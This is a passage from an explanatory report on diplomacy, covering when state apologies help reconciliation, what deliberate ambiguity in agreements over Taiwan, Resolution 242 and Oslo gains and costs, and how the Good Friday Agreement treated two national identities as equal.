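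Other acts then undercut these statements. Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi visited the Yasukuni Shrine every year from 2001 to 2006, including in October 2005, two months after he repeated Murayama's apology. The shrine honours Japan's war dead, including 14 leaders whom the Allies charged as major war criminals. China responded to the visits by suspending summits with him.

In December 2015 Japan and South Korea announced that they had "finally and irreversibly" resolved the dispute over the wartime brothels. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe apologised, and Japan agreed to put 1 billion yen into a South Korean foundation for the survivors but denied that this was legal compensation. South Korea said it would try to do something about a statue outside the Japanese embassy in Seoul that commemorates the women.

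Of the 47 survivors alive at the time, 34 accepted money. But others condemned the deal, much of the public thought the apology insincere, and a South Korean review in 2017 found that the government had not listened to the survivors enough. In 2018, South Korea announced that it would dissolve the foundation. A deal can therefore fail politically even when most of the surviving victims accept its payments.

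Relations have since improved without a major new apology. In 2023 South Korea announced that a domestic foundation would compensate Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies, and Japan reaffirmed its earlier statements. Lee Jae-myung, who had criticised such deals in opposition, said after becoming president in 2025 that he would not overturn them. In January 2026 he met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had often visited Yasukuni before taking office. They agreed to cooperate on DNA tests to identify the remains of labourers who died in a flooded Japanese mine in 1942. Shared worries about North Korea, China and American reliability probably explain the improvement better than anything Japan has said about the past.

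Japan's relations with China deteriorated sharply in late 2025 after Prime Minister Takaichi spoke about defending Taiwan. An apology for Japan's actions in the 1930s would not have settled that dispute.

Experiments suggest that Japanese apologies can still help. *Interstate Conciliation in the Shadow of Deep Historical Grievances* (2026) reports that a direct apology for war atrocities had positive effects in surveys in Japan and China. Japanese respondents thought the apology more sincere than Chinese respondents did, but they underestimated how willing the Chinese were to reconcile. In two South Korean experiments, one before and one after the 2023 deal, adding a promise to write a joint history textbook did not make an apology seem more sincere. South Koreans were more likely to find an apology sincere if they thought Japan had put a lot of effort into it, which suggests that Japan would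 have to actually produce the textbook.

### Can an apology do harm?

The political scientist Jennifer Lind argues that apologies between states are risky and often unnecessary. She compares Japan's relations with South Korea and Germany's with France in *Sorry States*, and summarises the argument in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Memory, Apologies, and International Reconciliation* (2008). Neighbours judge a country's intentions partly by how it remembers a war, so they become afraid when it denies or glorifies past atrocities. But an apology can provoke such denials from conservatives, who see it as an insult to veterans and the dead, and the neighbours then conclude that the country has not changed. In 2001 South Korea's president, Kim Dae-jung, who had accepted Japan's apology three years earlier, asked how his country could trust people who tried to forget the pain they had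 inflicted.

France and West Germany are Lind's main evidence that an apology is unnecessary. By the early 1960s the French saw the West Germans as their closest friends and security partners, although West German schools and commemorations still mostly ignored the country's crimes and focused on German suffering. The famous memorials and candid textbooks came later. As Lind puts it in Rorotoko's *Sorry States* (2009), "Reconciliation came first—then atonement." Britain and the United States likewise became West Germany's allies without apologising for firebombing its cities.

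These cases are strong evidence that former enemies can reconcile with little contrition, at least when they face a shared threat as serious as the Soviet Union. They are weaker evidence that apologies don't help, because France might have reconciled with West Germany faster after a fuller apology.

In Lind's view, the Soviet threat also explains why German apologies caused so little backlash. West German conservatives wanted reunification and protection, both of which required NATO's trust, so they had good reason to keep quiet. Apologies elsewhere have often caused an outcry. In survey experiments in Japan and the United States, *The Impact of Political Apologies on Public Opinion* (Kitagawa and Chu, 2021) found that apologies raised approval in the country receiving them but risked a backlash at home among nationalists, conservatives and people who did not consider the other country an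 important partner.

If this is right, apologies are safest when the two countries already need each other. That is also when they are most likely to reconcile even without an apology, so it is very hard to tell from history how much an apology contributed.

Backlash may do less damage among third parties. Researchers asked nearly 8,000 people in the United States to imagine a future Russian president apologising for the invasion of Ukraine. The apology improved their opinion of Russia and made them more willing to cooperate with it and buy its products. These benefits shrank only slightly if Ukraine rejected the apology or Russians protested against it. The apology also did not make Russia look weak, whereas Israeli officials have told interviewers they fear that a humiliating apology would make them look weak. But Americans have much less to fear from Russian nationalists than Ukrainians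 do, so the result is not evidence against Lind's argument about victims.

Lind recommends joint commemoration instead. At Reims cathedral in 1962 and Verdun cemetery in 1984, French and German leaders mourned what war had done to both peoples. She accepts that this plays down the crimes and is the wrong approach for anyone whose main goal is justice.

### Satisfaction and forgiveness

Psychologists have tested whether apologies lead groups to forgive each other, and the results are mixed. Catherine Philpot and Matthew Hornsey had Australian students read about deliberate wrongs that foreign governments and other groups had done to Australians long before. Some of the students, chosen at random, also read that the perpetrators had apologised. The apology did not increase forgiveness in any of the four experiments. *When the Underdog Apologizes* (Semenescu, 2026) notes that it did make participants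 more satisfied and the perpetrators seem more remorseful.

In six later studies, Hornsey and his collaborators found that gestures such as kneeling, bowing or crying increased satisfaction modestly but had no effect on forgiveness, according to PsyPost's *Physical displays of remorse make public apologies seem more genuine* (2019).

Apologies have worked better in other experiments. Ryan Brown, Michael Wohl and Julie Exline found that Canadian students were more willing to forgive the US military for accidentally killing Canadian soldiers if they read that the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had apologised. Blatz and colleagues point out that this harm was recent and accidental, while the Australian cases were old and intentional. Apologies between states often concern old, intentional harms.

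Blatz and colleagues also studied a real apology. In 2006 Canada apologised for a tax it had once imposed only on Chinese immigrants, and offered $20,000 to each surviving payer or widowed spouse. The researchers questioned 58 Chinese Canadian students and 59 others before and after the apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the apology favourably (5.07) but doubted (3.39) that the whole package would bring justice or prevent similar policies. Their warmth towards Canadians of European heritage rose from 4.75 to 4.96, a change that could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

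In a separate survey, Wohl and others found that Chinese Canadians were less forgiving a year after the apology than just before it. They attributed the decline to a lack of meaningful action. Neither study had a comparison group that received no apology, so other events could explain the changes.

The growing number of apologies may also make each one less valuable. Okimoto, Wenzel and Hornsey (2015), in *Apologies demanded yet devalued*, asked 128 Australians about a real Japanese apology to former prisoners of war, and reminded about half of the participants that public apologies had become very common.

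| Average rating (1 to 7) | Reminded | Not reminded |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for an apology, before reading about it | 5.64 | 5.12 |
| Sincerity of the apology | 4.95 | 5.59 |
| Forgiveness towards the Japanese | 5.05 | 5.48 |

The reminder made people want an apology more but value it less once they got it. All the participants read about the apology, so the experiment doesn't show whether the apology itself did any good. Okimoto and colleagues also cite a finding that only about one in ten Australians knew Japan had apologised for the war, which limits any effect the apology could have had on public opinion there.

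Much of the research suggests that victims forgive when they believe the apology is sincere. A delay can weaken that belief. In Wenzel, Lawrence-Wood and colleagues' *A Long Time Coming*, Australians read about an attack on Australian war graves in Libya, and found the Libyan government's apology less sincere if it came a year later instead of the next day. In a second study, commemorating the wrongdoing offset the damage done by a delay, perhaps because it showed that the offenders had used the time to reflect.

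Sincerity is also difficult to convey in a prepared text. *Why group apologies succeed and fail* (Wohl, Hornsey and Bennett, 2012) found that Canadians forgave less when an apology expressed complex emotions than when it expressed basic ones, because they doubted it was genuine. Shame is a complex emotion, yet Nunney and Manstead found that expressions of shame made British people more forgiving of the Irish Republican Army, as did promises to address inequality, distrust and threats to identity. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Grassroots actions promote forgiveness*, remorse from ordinary members of the offending group may persuade victims more than a government statement, because politicians have obvious reasons to pretend.

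Trust may be a better measure than forgiveness for a negotiator, because a government can sign a treaty with a country its people have not forgiven, but it has to trust that country to some extent. Semenescu found that an apology from Roma representatives increased trust among 178 ethnic Romanians. The 2007 experiments with Israelis and Palestinians, however, found no clear increase in confidence that a deal would hold. Trust in a neighbouring community is also quite different from trust in an enemy state, and none of the forgiveness studies measured whether a government changed its policy.

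### Abu Ghraib, Iran and Turkey

Photographs published in the spring of 2004 showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. President George W. Bush condemned the abuse on Arabic-language television but did not apologise. The next day, beside King Abdullah of Jordan, he said he had told the king he was sorry for the humiliation of the prisoners and their families, and equally sorry that people who saw the pictures did not understand America's true nature. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, then apologised to the victims before Congress and accepted responsibility, but stayed in office.

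A poll for the occupation authorities later that month found that 54% of Iraqis thought all Americans behaved like the guards. The figure might have been higher without the apologies. But Bush had made his apology to a foreign king, half of it was about his own country's reputation, and the army responsible was still occupying Iraq.

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had made a different kind of partial apology to Iran in March 2000. She acknowledged that the United States had helped to overthrow Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh in 1953, called American support for Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War shortsighted, and lifted import bans on carpets, caviar and pistachios, but she did not apologise. In the same speech, she complained that unelected people controlled Iran's military, courts and police. The most powerful of them, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, replied that an admission so many years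 later did Iran no good when America might be committing similar crimes now. He might have rejected a full apology too, but Albright had made it easy for him by combining her admission with an attack on his authority.

Israel's apology to Turkey went better. In May 2010 Israeli commandos killed nine activists, eight of them Turkish citizens, on a ship trying to break the blockade of Gaza. Turkey demanded an apology and compensation, and expelled the Israeli ambassador in 2011 when Israel would express only regret. On 22 March 2013, at the end of President Barack Obama's visit to Israel, Binyamin Netanyahu telephoned the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, apologised for any mistakes that might have led to loss of life, and agreed to arrange compensation. Erdoğan accepted the apology.

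The apology was heavily qualified, since Netanyahu did not say the raid itself was wrong. But it contained the word Turkey had insisted on, and both countries wanted to cooperate because of the war in Syria. Ambassadors returned only in 2016, after Israel agreed to pay $20 million. Later disputes over Gaza damaged relations again, so the apology settled little beyond the quarrel over the ship.

### Conditions for a useful apology

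An apology is more likely to help if the other side has asked for it and the wording meets that request. Meeting the request matters more than how complete the apology is. Adenauer and Netanyahu both hedged about responsibility, but each met a condition set by the other government. The 2015 agreement between Japan and South Korea met both governments' conditions but did not win over the wider public, whose support it needed to last.

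The apologising country's later actions have to match its words. Koizumi's shrine visits, the disappointment of Chinese Canadians and the South Korean experiments all support this. Payment can be one of those actions if the recipients see it as redress, as many Israelis eventually did. But it may not be enough. When Japanese respondents in another experiment judged hypothetical American apologies for the atomic bombings, compensation made little difference.

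Both governments also need some other reason to want better relations. Israel needed money and West Germany needed respectability, while Israel and Turkey were both worried about Syria. An apology probably works best when it removes an obstacle to a deal that leaders already want. If a leader cannot stop prominent allies from contradicting the apology, the kind of joint ceremony Lind recommends is probably safer.

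## What does deliberate ambiguity in an agreement buy and cost?

Leaders who apologise or renounce a claim may anger their supporters. Negotiators can sometimes spare leaders on both sides from having to do this by using **constructive ambiguity**, deliberately vague wording that lets each side read an agreement as consistent with its own claims. Both sides can then sign while keeping their contradictory positions, as the Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* explains.

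Negotiators can choose a word with two readings, issue slightly different versions in each language, or leave out the disputed point. The United States and China have done all three over Taiwan.

### Taiwan and the Shanghai Communiqué

When President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, the United States still recognised the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan, as the government of all of China, and had a treaty to defend it. The communist government in Beijing considered Taiwan a Chinese province and would not bargain over its sovereignty. But Nixon and his hosts wanted to work together against the Soviet Union.

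Most of the communiqué they issued in Shanghai is clear. In a press briefing reproduced with the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Text of Joint Communique* (1972), Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger said the two sides had decided not to pretend to agree where they did not. Each side stated its views on Vietnam, Korea and Japan separately, and each government published a version with its own views first.

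The ambiguity is in the American paragraph on Taiwan. The United States "acknowledges" the view, which it attributes to "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait", that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it. It adds that it "does not challenge that position".

Acknowledging a claim can mean admitting that it is true or just noting that someone makes it. Attributing the claim to "all Chinese" favours the second reading, because the sentence only reports what other people believe. This was accurate for Beijing and Taipei, since each government claimed to be the only government of China, but it left out islanders who wanted independence and could not safely say so under martial law. The paragraph also leaves open which government "China" refers to. Taiwan's ambassador, James Shen, soon asked Kissinger why the United States did not challenge Beijing's claim to govern all of China.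 Kissinger replied that it had said no such thing, according to the official record in Foreign Relations of the United States.

American troops on the island were a harder problem, because the United States would have to move them. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972) records Kissinger and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, discussing the wording on 25 February. Kissinger said critics at home would accuse Nixon of "being taken in" if he promised an unconditional reduction. But China would not accept a condition on reducing troops in what it considered its own territory. Kissinger had suggested linking the reduction to lower tension in the area. Zhou objected that people would ask "what area?", and that there was no longer any tension in the Taiwan Strait. In the final text, the United States nevertheless said it would reduce its forces "as the tension in the area diminishes".

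In the same conversation, Kissinger told Zhou that the United States intended to withdraw 3,000 troops, about 40% of the total, within a year. It would do so in any event, but wanted to present the withdrawal as its own decision. This fairly clear private promise probably made the vague public sentence safer for China to accept.

The communiqué does not mention the American defence treaty with Taiwan, because China refused to sign any text that reaffirmed it. Kissinger reaffirmed the treaty orally in Shanghai and asked reporters not to raise it again.

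The mismatch between the English and Chinese texts dates from 1979, when the two countries established diplomatic relations. In the English version of that year's communiqué, the United States again "acknowledges" the Chinese position. According to the UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *The One-China Policy*, Chinese negotiators insisted on translating this as *chengren*, which is closer to "recognises". The 1972 Chinese text had used a weaker verb, meaning "is aware". The United States maintains that only the English version conveys its position. The two governments still use different wording for the same thing, including different names for the dialogue on AI that they opened in 2026.

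### Resolution 242

In June 1967, Israel captured Sinai and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. The English text of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242* (1967), adopted that November, called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text, quoted in *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five*, has "des territoires occupés lors du récent conflit". Naharnet's *The Tricky UN Resolution on Middle East Peace* explains that "des" here includes the definite article, so the French means "from *the* territories", which sounds like all of them.

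The missing word was left out of the English text on purpose. India, Mali and Nigeria had proposed a draft that said "all the territories", but the British, who wrote the version that passed, did not adopt it. Michael Stewart, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in 1969 that the omission of "all" was deliberate.

Both sides can quote the rest of the resolution in their favor. Israel can point to every state's right to "secure and recognized boundaries", which suggests that the old lines might move. Arab governments can point to the preamble, which rules out acquiring territory by war. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, and Israel, Egypt and Jordan all accepted it but disagreed about what it meant.

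### Why this suits sacred claims

Nobody has to renounce anything in an ambiguous text, so neither public sees a taboo trade-off. The table shows what each side's leaders could tell their people about these two texts and about the 1993 Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which postponed the final settlement.

| Text | One side could say | The other side could say |
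|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Communiqué | China: the Americans accept that Taiwan is ours, and their troops will leave | United States: we noted what the Chinese believe and kept our treaty with Taiwan |
| Resolution 242 | Israel: we can keep some of the land if we need it for secure borders | Egypt and Jordan: Israel must leave the land it took |
| Oslo accords | Israel: we have not promised a state or given up any of Jerusalem | PLO: we will soon negotiate a state with Jerusalem as its capital |

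This is almost the reverse of an honest reframing, because both publics read the same words but each hears a different explanation.

Ambiguous wording does not win everyone over. When the Israeli government publicly accepted withdrawal under Resolution 242 in 1970, Menachem Begin took his party out of the coalition, although the English text would have let Israel keep some land. The PLO rejected the resolution until 1988, largely because it mentions Palestinians only as a "refugee problem" and does not recognise them as a nation, an objection that vagueness about land did not address. None of the experiments with Israelis and Palestinians tested vague wording, so there is no direct evidence on how absolutists react to it. The Begin and PLO cases suggest that it mostly helps leaders who already want to sign.

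### The bill arrives later

Liff and Lin (2022), in *The “One China” Framework at 50 (1972–2022)*, argue that the ambiguity over Taiwan allowed the United States and Japan to cooperate with China after two decades of hostility, helped keep the peace, and left Taiwan enough autonomy to grow rich and become a democracy. They also argue that it contributed to today's friction.

Deliberate ambiguity has caused the most trouble where an agreement required someone to act. In 1978, the United States and China set aside the question of American arms sales to Taiwan so that they could establish relations. They were arguing about it again by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. “One-China” Policy and Taiwan* (2025). The United States then said it intended to reduce its sales gradually, "leading over a period of time to a final resolution", but President Ronald Reagan assured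 Taiwan that he had not agreed to an end date. More than 40 years later, the sales continue, and China accuses the United States of breaking its word.

China has also hardened its interpretation of the agreement. Liff and Lin write that it now presents its own principle, that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic, as a universal consensus, and demands that the United States follow a "genuine" one-China policy instead of a "fake" one. Kissinger and Zhou each knew what the other meant, but their successors had only the text to go on. Taiwan's democratisation also made the phrase "all Chinese on either side" much harder to defend.

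A single verb can still matter in diplomacy over Taiwan. American officials have long said they "do not support" Taiwanese independence. At the White House in September 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly pressed Donald Trump for the first time to "oppose" it, as Gan and Jiang (2026) report in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*. They quote a former US official, Jennifer Welch, who thinks "opposing" would imply an active effort to contain independence. The old wording has survived, though under much more pressure. The American summary of the meeting did not mention Taiwan at all, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). When the two presidents met again in November, even China's state news agency reported only that Trump "does not support" independence (Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026)).

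The ambiguity in Resolution 242 has had worse results. In *Conceived in Law*, Lynk argues that it has let Israel claim to comply while continuing to occupy and settle the land it values most. He thinks the resolution, under a careful legal reading, still obliges Israel to withdraw. The Jerusalem research institute JCFA has published the opposite reading, that Israel need only withdraw to borders the parties agree on. Each side can quote an official text when it accuses the other of bad faith.

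Egypt and Israel did better once they replaced the vague "territories" with a specific line. Their 1979 treaty required Israel to withdraw to the old international boundary in Sinai. They still disagreed about where that boundary ran at Taba, a small beach resort, but arbitrators could settle the question by working out where the old boundary pillars had stood. They would have had much less to go on if asked to decide what "territories" meant. The arbitrators ruled mostly for Egypt in 1988, and Israel handed over Taba the following year.

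### Oslo

The recognition in the Oslo accords was precise but unequal. In letters of 9 September 1993, the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, recognised Israel's right to exist in peace and security. Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, recognised the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people, which is much less than recognising a right to a state.

In the declaration they signed four days later, the two sides put off Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders until talks due to start by the beginning of the third year of a five-year interim period. They agreed to base the final settlement on Resolution 242, so they also inherited the argument over "territories". People still disagree about what Oslo promised. An article in The Generation, for example, describes the interim period as leading to an eventual two-state solution, but neither the letters nor the declaration mentions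 a Palestinian state.

Leaving the final status open might have been tolerable if the interim rules had been clear. In a 1995 agreement, Israel agreed to withdraw its forces from more of the West Bank in three stages, but the text did not specify how much land each stage would cover. Palestinians expected the withdrawals to cover most of the West Bank, while Israel held that the amount was its own decision. The two sides had to negotiate again in 1998 to settle on 13% for the first two stages, and Israel never carried out the third. The 1993 declaration also did not ban settlement building, and the number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank, excluding East Jerusalem, rose from about 110,000 in 1993 to nearly 200,000 in 2000. Many Palestinians concluded that Israel was using construction to decide the final borders.

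Vague wording was only one of several causes of the failure. Hamas bombed Israeli buses, and an Israeli opponent of the accords assassinated Rabin in 1995. But the open questions gave opponents on both sides several years to wreck the process, and a reason to act before those questions were settled.

### The Prespa Agreement

Greece and its northern neighbour eventually took the opposite approach. When Yugoslavia broke up in 1991, one of its republics became independent as the Republic of Macedonia. Greece has a region also called Macedonia, and many Greeks thought the new state was claiming both their territory and the heritage of Alexander the Great. Many of the new state's citizens saw the name as central to their identity. The country joined the United Nations in 1993 under a provisional name, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", which left the dispute unresolved. Greece blocked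 its invitation to NATO in 2008.

In the Prespa Agreement of June 2018, the two governments agreed on the name North Macedonia for all uses at home and abroad. North Macedonia would amend its constitution and replace official documents for international use within five years. Its language would still be called Macedonian. The agreement also states that "Macedonia" and "Macedonian" refer to a different history and culture in each country. The terms therefore still have two meanings, but the agreement now states both explicitly.

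This precision made ratification difficult. In a referendum that September, more than 90% of voters in the future North Macedonia approved the deal, but opponents stayed at home and turnout was 37%, below the 50% needed for a valid result. The country's parliament passed the constitutional amendments in January 2019 with 81 votes, one more than it needed. The Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, lost his coalition partner over the deal and got it through the Greek parliament by 153 votes to 146. He lost the next election, though probably more because of the economy than the deal.

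North Macedonia joined NATO in March 2020. It also expected progress towards joining the European Union, but France and then Bulgaria blocked it, which weakened the domestic case for the compromise. Bulgaria's objections, too, were about history and language. In May 2024 a new president, Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova, called the country "Macedonia" at her inauguration, and the Greek ambassador walked out. But the new name remains in the constitution, and the Greek party that had opposed the deal kept to it in government. The 2024 dispute was about whether the president had broken the agreement, which anyone could check against the text.

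Prespa is a favourable case for precision because the two countries had not fought a war over the name, and NATO membership was a large reward for settling the dispute.

### Do vague agreements last?

*Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane 2019) reviews statistical studies of what makes peace last. In one, only 58% of 216 peace agreements signed between 1975 and 2011 ended the violence for at least five years. In another, which covered 48 ceasefires in wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997, the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found that peace lasted longer where the terms specified what counted as compliance and provided for monitoring, buffer zones and ways of handling accidents. *Intrastate peace agreements and the durability of peace*, a study of civil wars from 1946 to 2010, similarly found that carefully designed agreements lasted longer.

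Enemies who are ready for peace may find it easier to agree on details. Fortna (2003) tries to address this in *Scraps of Paper?* by controlling for factors such as how decisively one side won. A bigger limitation is that these studies do not measure vagueness itself. A ceasefire with exact troop lines and nothing about sovereignty could count as a strong agreement, so the research supports precision about obligations but does not show that vagueness about status does harm.

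The studies also leave out the agreements that nobody signed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precise deal has a 30% chance of being signed and then an 80% chance of lasting, while a vague one has a 60% chance of being signed and then a 50% chance of lasting. The precise deal brings lasting peace 24% of the time and the vague one 30%, so a mediator might reasonably choose the vague text even though it is more likely to fail once signed. If the vague deal's chance of lasting fell below 40%, the precise one would be better. Troitskiy, in *When is 'Enough' Enough?*, argues that ambiguity can help to close a deal, and one of his cases is the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. The Minsk agreements also show the risk. The 2015 agreement required "foreign armed formations" to leave but did not name Russia, which denied having any there, and in 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine.

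### Where to be vague

A negotiator can test a vague clause by asking whether both sides could carry out the agreement for years while believing different things about it. They usually can if the clause is about history, principle or ultimate status. Israel could leave Sinai without agreeing with Egypt on who was to blame for the 1967 war, and American diplomats could work in Beijing without accepting that Taiwan was a province of China.

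Deliberate ambiguity usually doesn't work in a clause that requires someone to act. Once troops have to leave, or inspectors have to enter a building, somebody must decide how many, where and by when. If the text doesn't settle this, the stronger side usually will, and the other side will call it cheating. Vague verification terms are worse, because they leave no agreed way to find out who is right.

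In 1967, UN Resolution 242 called for Israeli "withdrawal from territories" but left out the difficult part, which was how much territory. An open question about status can also become a practical one, as Taiwan's did with every arms sale. Negotiators who leave status open therefore need exact rules for what neither side may do in the meantime and how the question will eventually be decided. The Oslo Accords set a timetable for talks but no procedure if they failed, whereas Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement left sovereignty open and specified that a vote could settle it.

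## How did the Good Friday Agreement treat two national identities as equal?

Northern Ireland's two main communities disagree about which country it should belong to. Unionists, most of them Protestant, want it to stay in the United Kingdom. Nationalists, most of them Catholic, want it to join the rest of Ireland. About 3,500 people died in the Troubles, the conflict over this question that began in the late 1960s. On 10 April 1998, Good Friday, the British and Irish governments and most of the region's parties reached a settlement that did not require either community to give up its claim.

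### What the two governments recognised

*The Agreement* calls the two communities' aspirations "equally legitimate". Both cannot be fulfilled, so the British and Irish governments accepted a principle of consent, under which Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom unless a majority of its people vote to leave. If they vote for a united Ireland, both governments have a "binding obligation" to legislate for it. The British minister for Northern Ireland must call a vote if a majority for unity looks likely, but the text does not specify what evidence would show this.

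**Parity of esteem** is the principle that the state gives both communities' identities equal respect. The Agreement requires whichever country governs Northern Ireland to do so with "rigorous impartiality", which protects nationalists now and would protect unionists in a united Ireland. It also recognises the "birthright" of people from Northern Ireland to "identify themselves and be accepted as Irish or British, or both", and they can hold both citizenships even if sovereignty changes.

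Ireland replaced Articles 2 and 3 of its 1937 constitution, which had claimed the whole island as national territory. The new articles express a "firm will" to unite the island's people, but only peacefully and with majority consent in both North and South. Dropping the claim was close to a purely symbolic concession, because Dublin had never governed the North and the change did not move the border.

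Dublin made this concession conditionally. Irish voters approved the new articles in May 1998, but the articles would take effect only when the Irish government declared that the agreement obliged it to make the change. If it made no declaration within a year, or a longer period set by law, the old claim would stay. The change took effect on 2 December 1999, the day the new government in Belfast received its powers.

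Most of the other provisions were partly symbolic and partly material:

| Provision | Symbolic part | Material part |
|---|---|---|
| New Irish articles | Ireland drops its territorial claim | None immediately |
| Birthright | Both states accept both identities | A right to both passports |
| Consent | Both goals are legitimate | A rule for changing sovereignty |
| Power-sharing | A unionist and a nationalist lead the government together | Ministries and vetoes for both communities |
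| Police reform | A new name and badge | New recruitment and oversight |
| Prisoner releases | To many victims, an insult | More than 400 people go free |
| Disarmament | To many republicans, a surrender | Fewer weapons |

Under power-sharing, the Assembly elected a first minister and a deputy first minister as a pair, who needed the support of majorities of both unionist and nationalist members. Parties received the other ministries in proportion to their seats.

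The governments promised to free most paramilitary prisoners within two years if their organisations kept to a ceasefire. The parties promised only to use "any influence they may have" to get the paramilitaries to disarm in the same period. This vague wording helped them sign but caused years of argument. Most of the prisoners were out by the summer of 2000, while the Irish Republican Army (IRA) did not finish disarming until 2005. Unionists therefore had to accept the most painful material terms long before they got disarmament, the one they most wanted.

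### The referendums

In May 1998, 71.1% of voters in Northern Ireland approved the agreement on a turnout of 81%, and 94.4% in the Republic approved the constitutional change on a turnout of 56%. *The 1998 Referenda on 'The Agreement'* (Melaugh and McKenna) explains that officials counted the northern votes as a single constituency, so nobody knows exactly how each community voted. It cites estimates that 51% to 53% of Protestants and 96% or 97% of Catholics voted yes. A survey reported in *The Erosion of Consent* (Hayes, McAllister and Dowds, 2005) puts the figures at 57% and 99%.

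The lower Protestant figure fits the official result better. If Catholics cast about 40% of the votes and 99% of Catholic voters voted yes, only about 53% of other voters can have done so.

Protestant support did not last. In the surveys that Hayes and colleagues analysed, the share of Protestants who would vote yes again fell to 47% in 2000 and 46% in 2003, while Catholic support was still 96%. In 1998, 56% of Protestants thought nationalists had gained more from the agreement and only 1% thought unionists had. The share who thought nationalists had gained more rose to three-quarters by 2003.

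Some Protestants who had supported the agreement later turned against it, even though unionists had kept the union and Ireland had dropped its claim to Northern Ireland. One reason is probably that unionists had once run Northern Ireland on their own, so equal treatment took something away from them. Renaming the police, for example, upset many people who remembered the roughly 300 officers killed in the Troubles. But the Protestants who turned against the agreement mainly blamed an Assembly and government that did not work, which more recognition would not have fixed.

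### Flags and the Irish language

The agreement says public symbols should promote "mutual respect rather than division", but does not say which flag a city hall should fly. Nationalists tend to argue that equal respect requires both national flags or neither. Unionists reply that Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom by consent, so its flag is the British one.

In December 2012 Belfast City Council voted to fly the British flag on certain days instead of all year, a compromise proposed by the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist. Loyalists, the more militant supporters of the union, protested for months and attacked Alliance offices. More than 100 police officers were injured in the unrest.

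The Irish language has caused a longer dispute. In 1998 the British government promised "resolute action" to promote it, and in 2006 it promised an Irish language act, which unionists then blocked in the Assembly. In December 2016 a minister from the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) cut £50,000 of grants for people to attend Irish courses. A few weeks later the nationalist party Sinn Féin brought down Northern Ireland's government, mainly over a costly heating subsidy. It then made an Irish language act one of its main conditions for returning, and Northern Ireland had no government of its own for three years.

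The UK Parliament, rather than the Northern Ireland Assembly, eventually passed the Identity and Language (Northern Ireland) Act 2022. The act gives Irish official recognition and repeals a 1737 law that kept the language out of the courts. It also creates an Irish Language Commissioner and, to balance this, a commissioner for the Ulster Scots and Ulster British tradition. The first and deputy first ministers must jointly approve the Irish commissioner's standards for public bodies, so either minister can block them.

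The first Irish language commissioner, Pól Deeds, did not take office until late 2025. Ó Liatháin (2026), in *Progress being made on language standards in North despite opposition*, reports that six months later he was preparing to draft the language standards while under sustained attack from a small group of unionist activists.

The Northern Ireland government also has a separate legal duty to adopt an Irish language strategy. In 2026 the High Court found for the third time that the government was breaching it, according to Tuairisc.ie's *An Roinn Pobal ‘ag déanamh a ndíchill’ straitéis Ghaeilge a fhorbairt*. The responsible minister, Gordon Lyons of the DUP, partly blamed a department run by Sinn Féin for replying more than three months late. The Department for Communities' *Letter to Speakers Office* (2026) records that officials had told the court the Irish and Ulster-Scots strategies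 could no longer reach ministers for a decision before the next election.

The public may be less divided than the politicians. 4ni's *Public Support for Irish and Ulster-Scots Revealed in New Survey* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of 1,244 adults, 56% said Irish contributes to the richness and diversity of Northern Ireland and 45% said the same of Ulster-Scots. Catholics and Protestants could still have answered very differently, since these figures combine both groups.

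### The DeSouza case

Emma DeSouza comes from Northern Ireland, considers herself only Irish and has never held a British passport. In December 2015 her American husband, Jake, applied for a residence card under European Union rules as the husband of an Irish citizen. The Home Office refused, because British law had made her a British citizen at birth and the rules excluded spouses of people who were also British. It told her to reapply as a British citizen or renounce her British citizenship.

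The couple argued that the birthright clause let her be accepted as Irish only. They won at first, but lost when the government appealed. The Upper Tribunal pointed out in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Jake Parker de Souza* (2019) that Parliament had never put the clause into British law. It added that nationality cannot depend on "an undisclosed state of mind". It also reasoned that if the clause stopped Britain from making a baby British at birth, it would also stop Ireland from making the baby Irish, and the child would be stateless.

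The point about Parliament is strong, but the one about statelessness is weaker. Since 2001, Irish law has let most people born in Northern Ireland take up Irish citizenship by doing something only a citizen can do, such as applying for a passport. Anyone born there with no other nationality becomes Irish automatically. Britain could pass a similar law.

DeSouza could have renounced British citizenship for £200, but she refused because that would have meant admitting that she had been British. She fought the case for five years instead. Her refusal looks much like the defence of a sacred value, although the couple were also campaigning for other families. The Irish government backed her and told Ireland's parliament that the ruling did not define Britain's obligations under the agreement (Oireachtas, 2019).

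In May 2020 the Home Office temporarily opened an EU residence scheme to relatives of British citizens from Northern Ireland, including those who were also Irish. DeSouza dropped a further appeal and called the change "an unbridled win", according to BBC News' *Emma DeSouza withdraws Home Office court appeal*. But government sources denied conceding anything, and the law still treated her as British, so the couple had a practical remedy but not the recognition they had gone to court for.

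### Brexit

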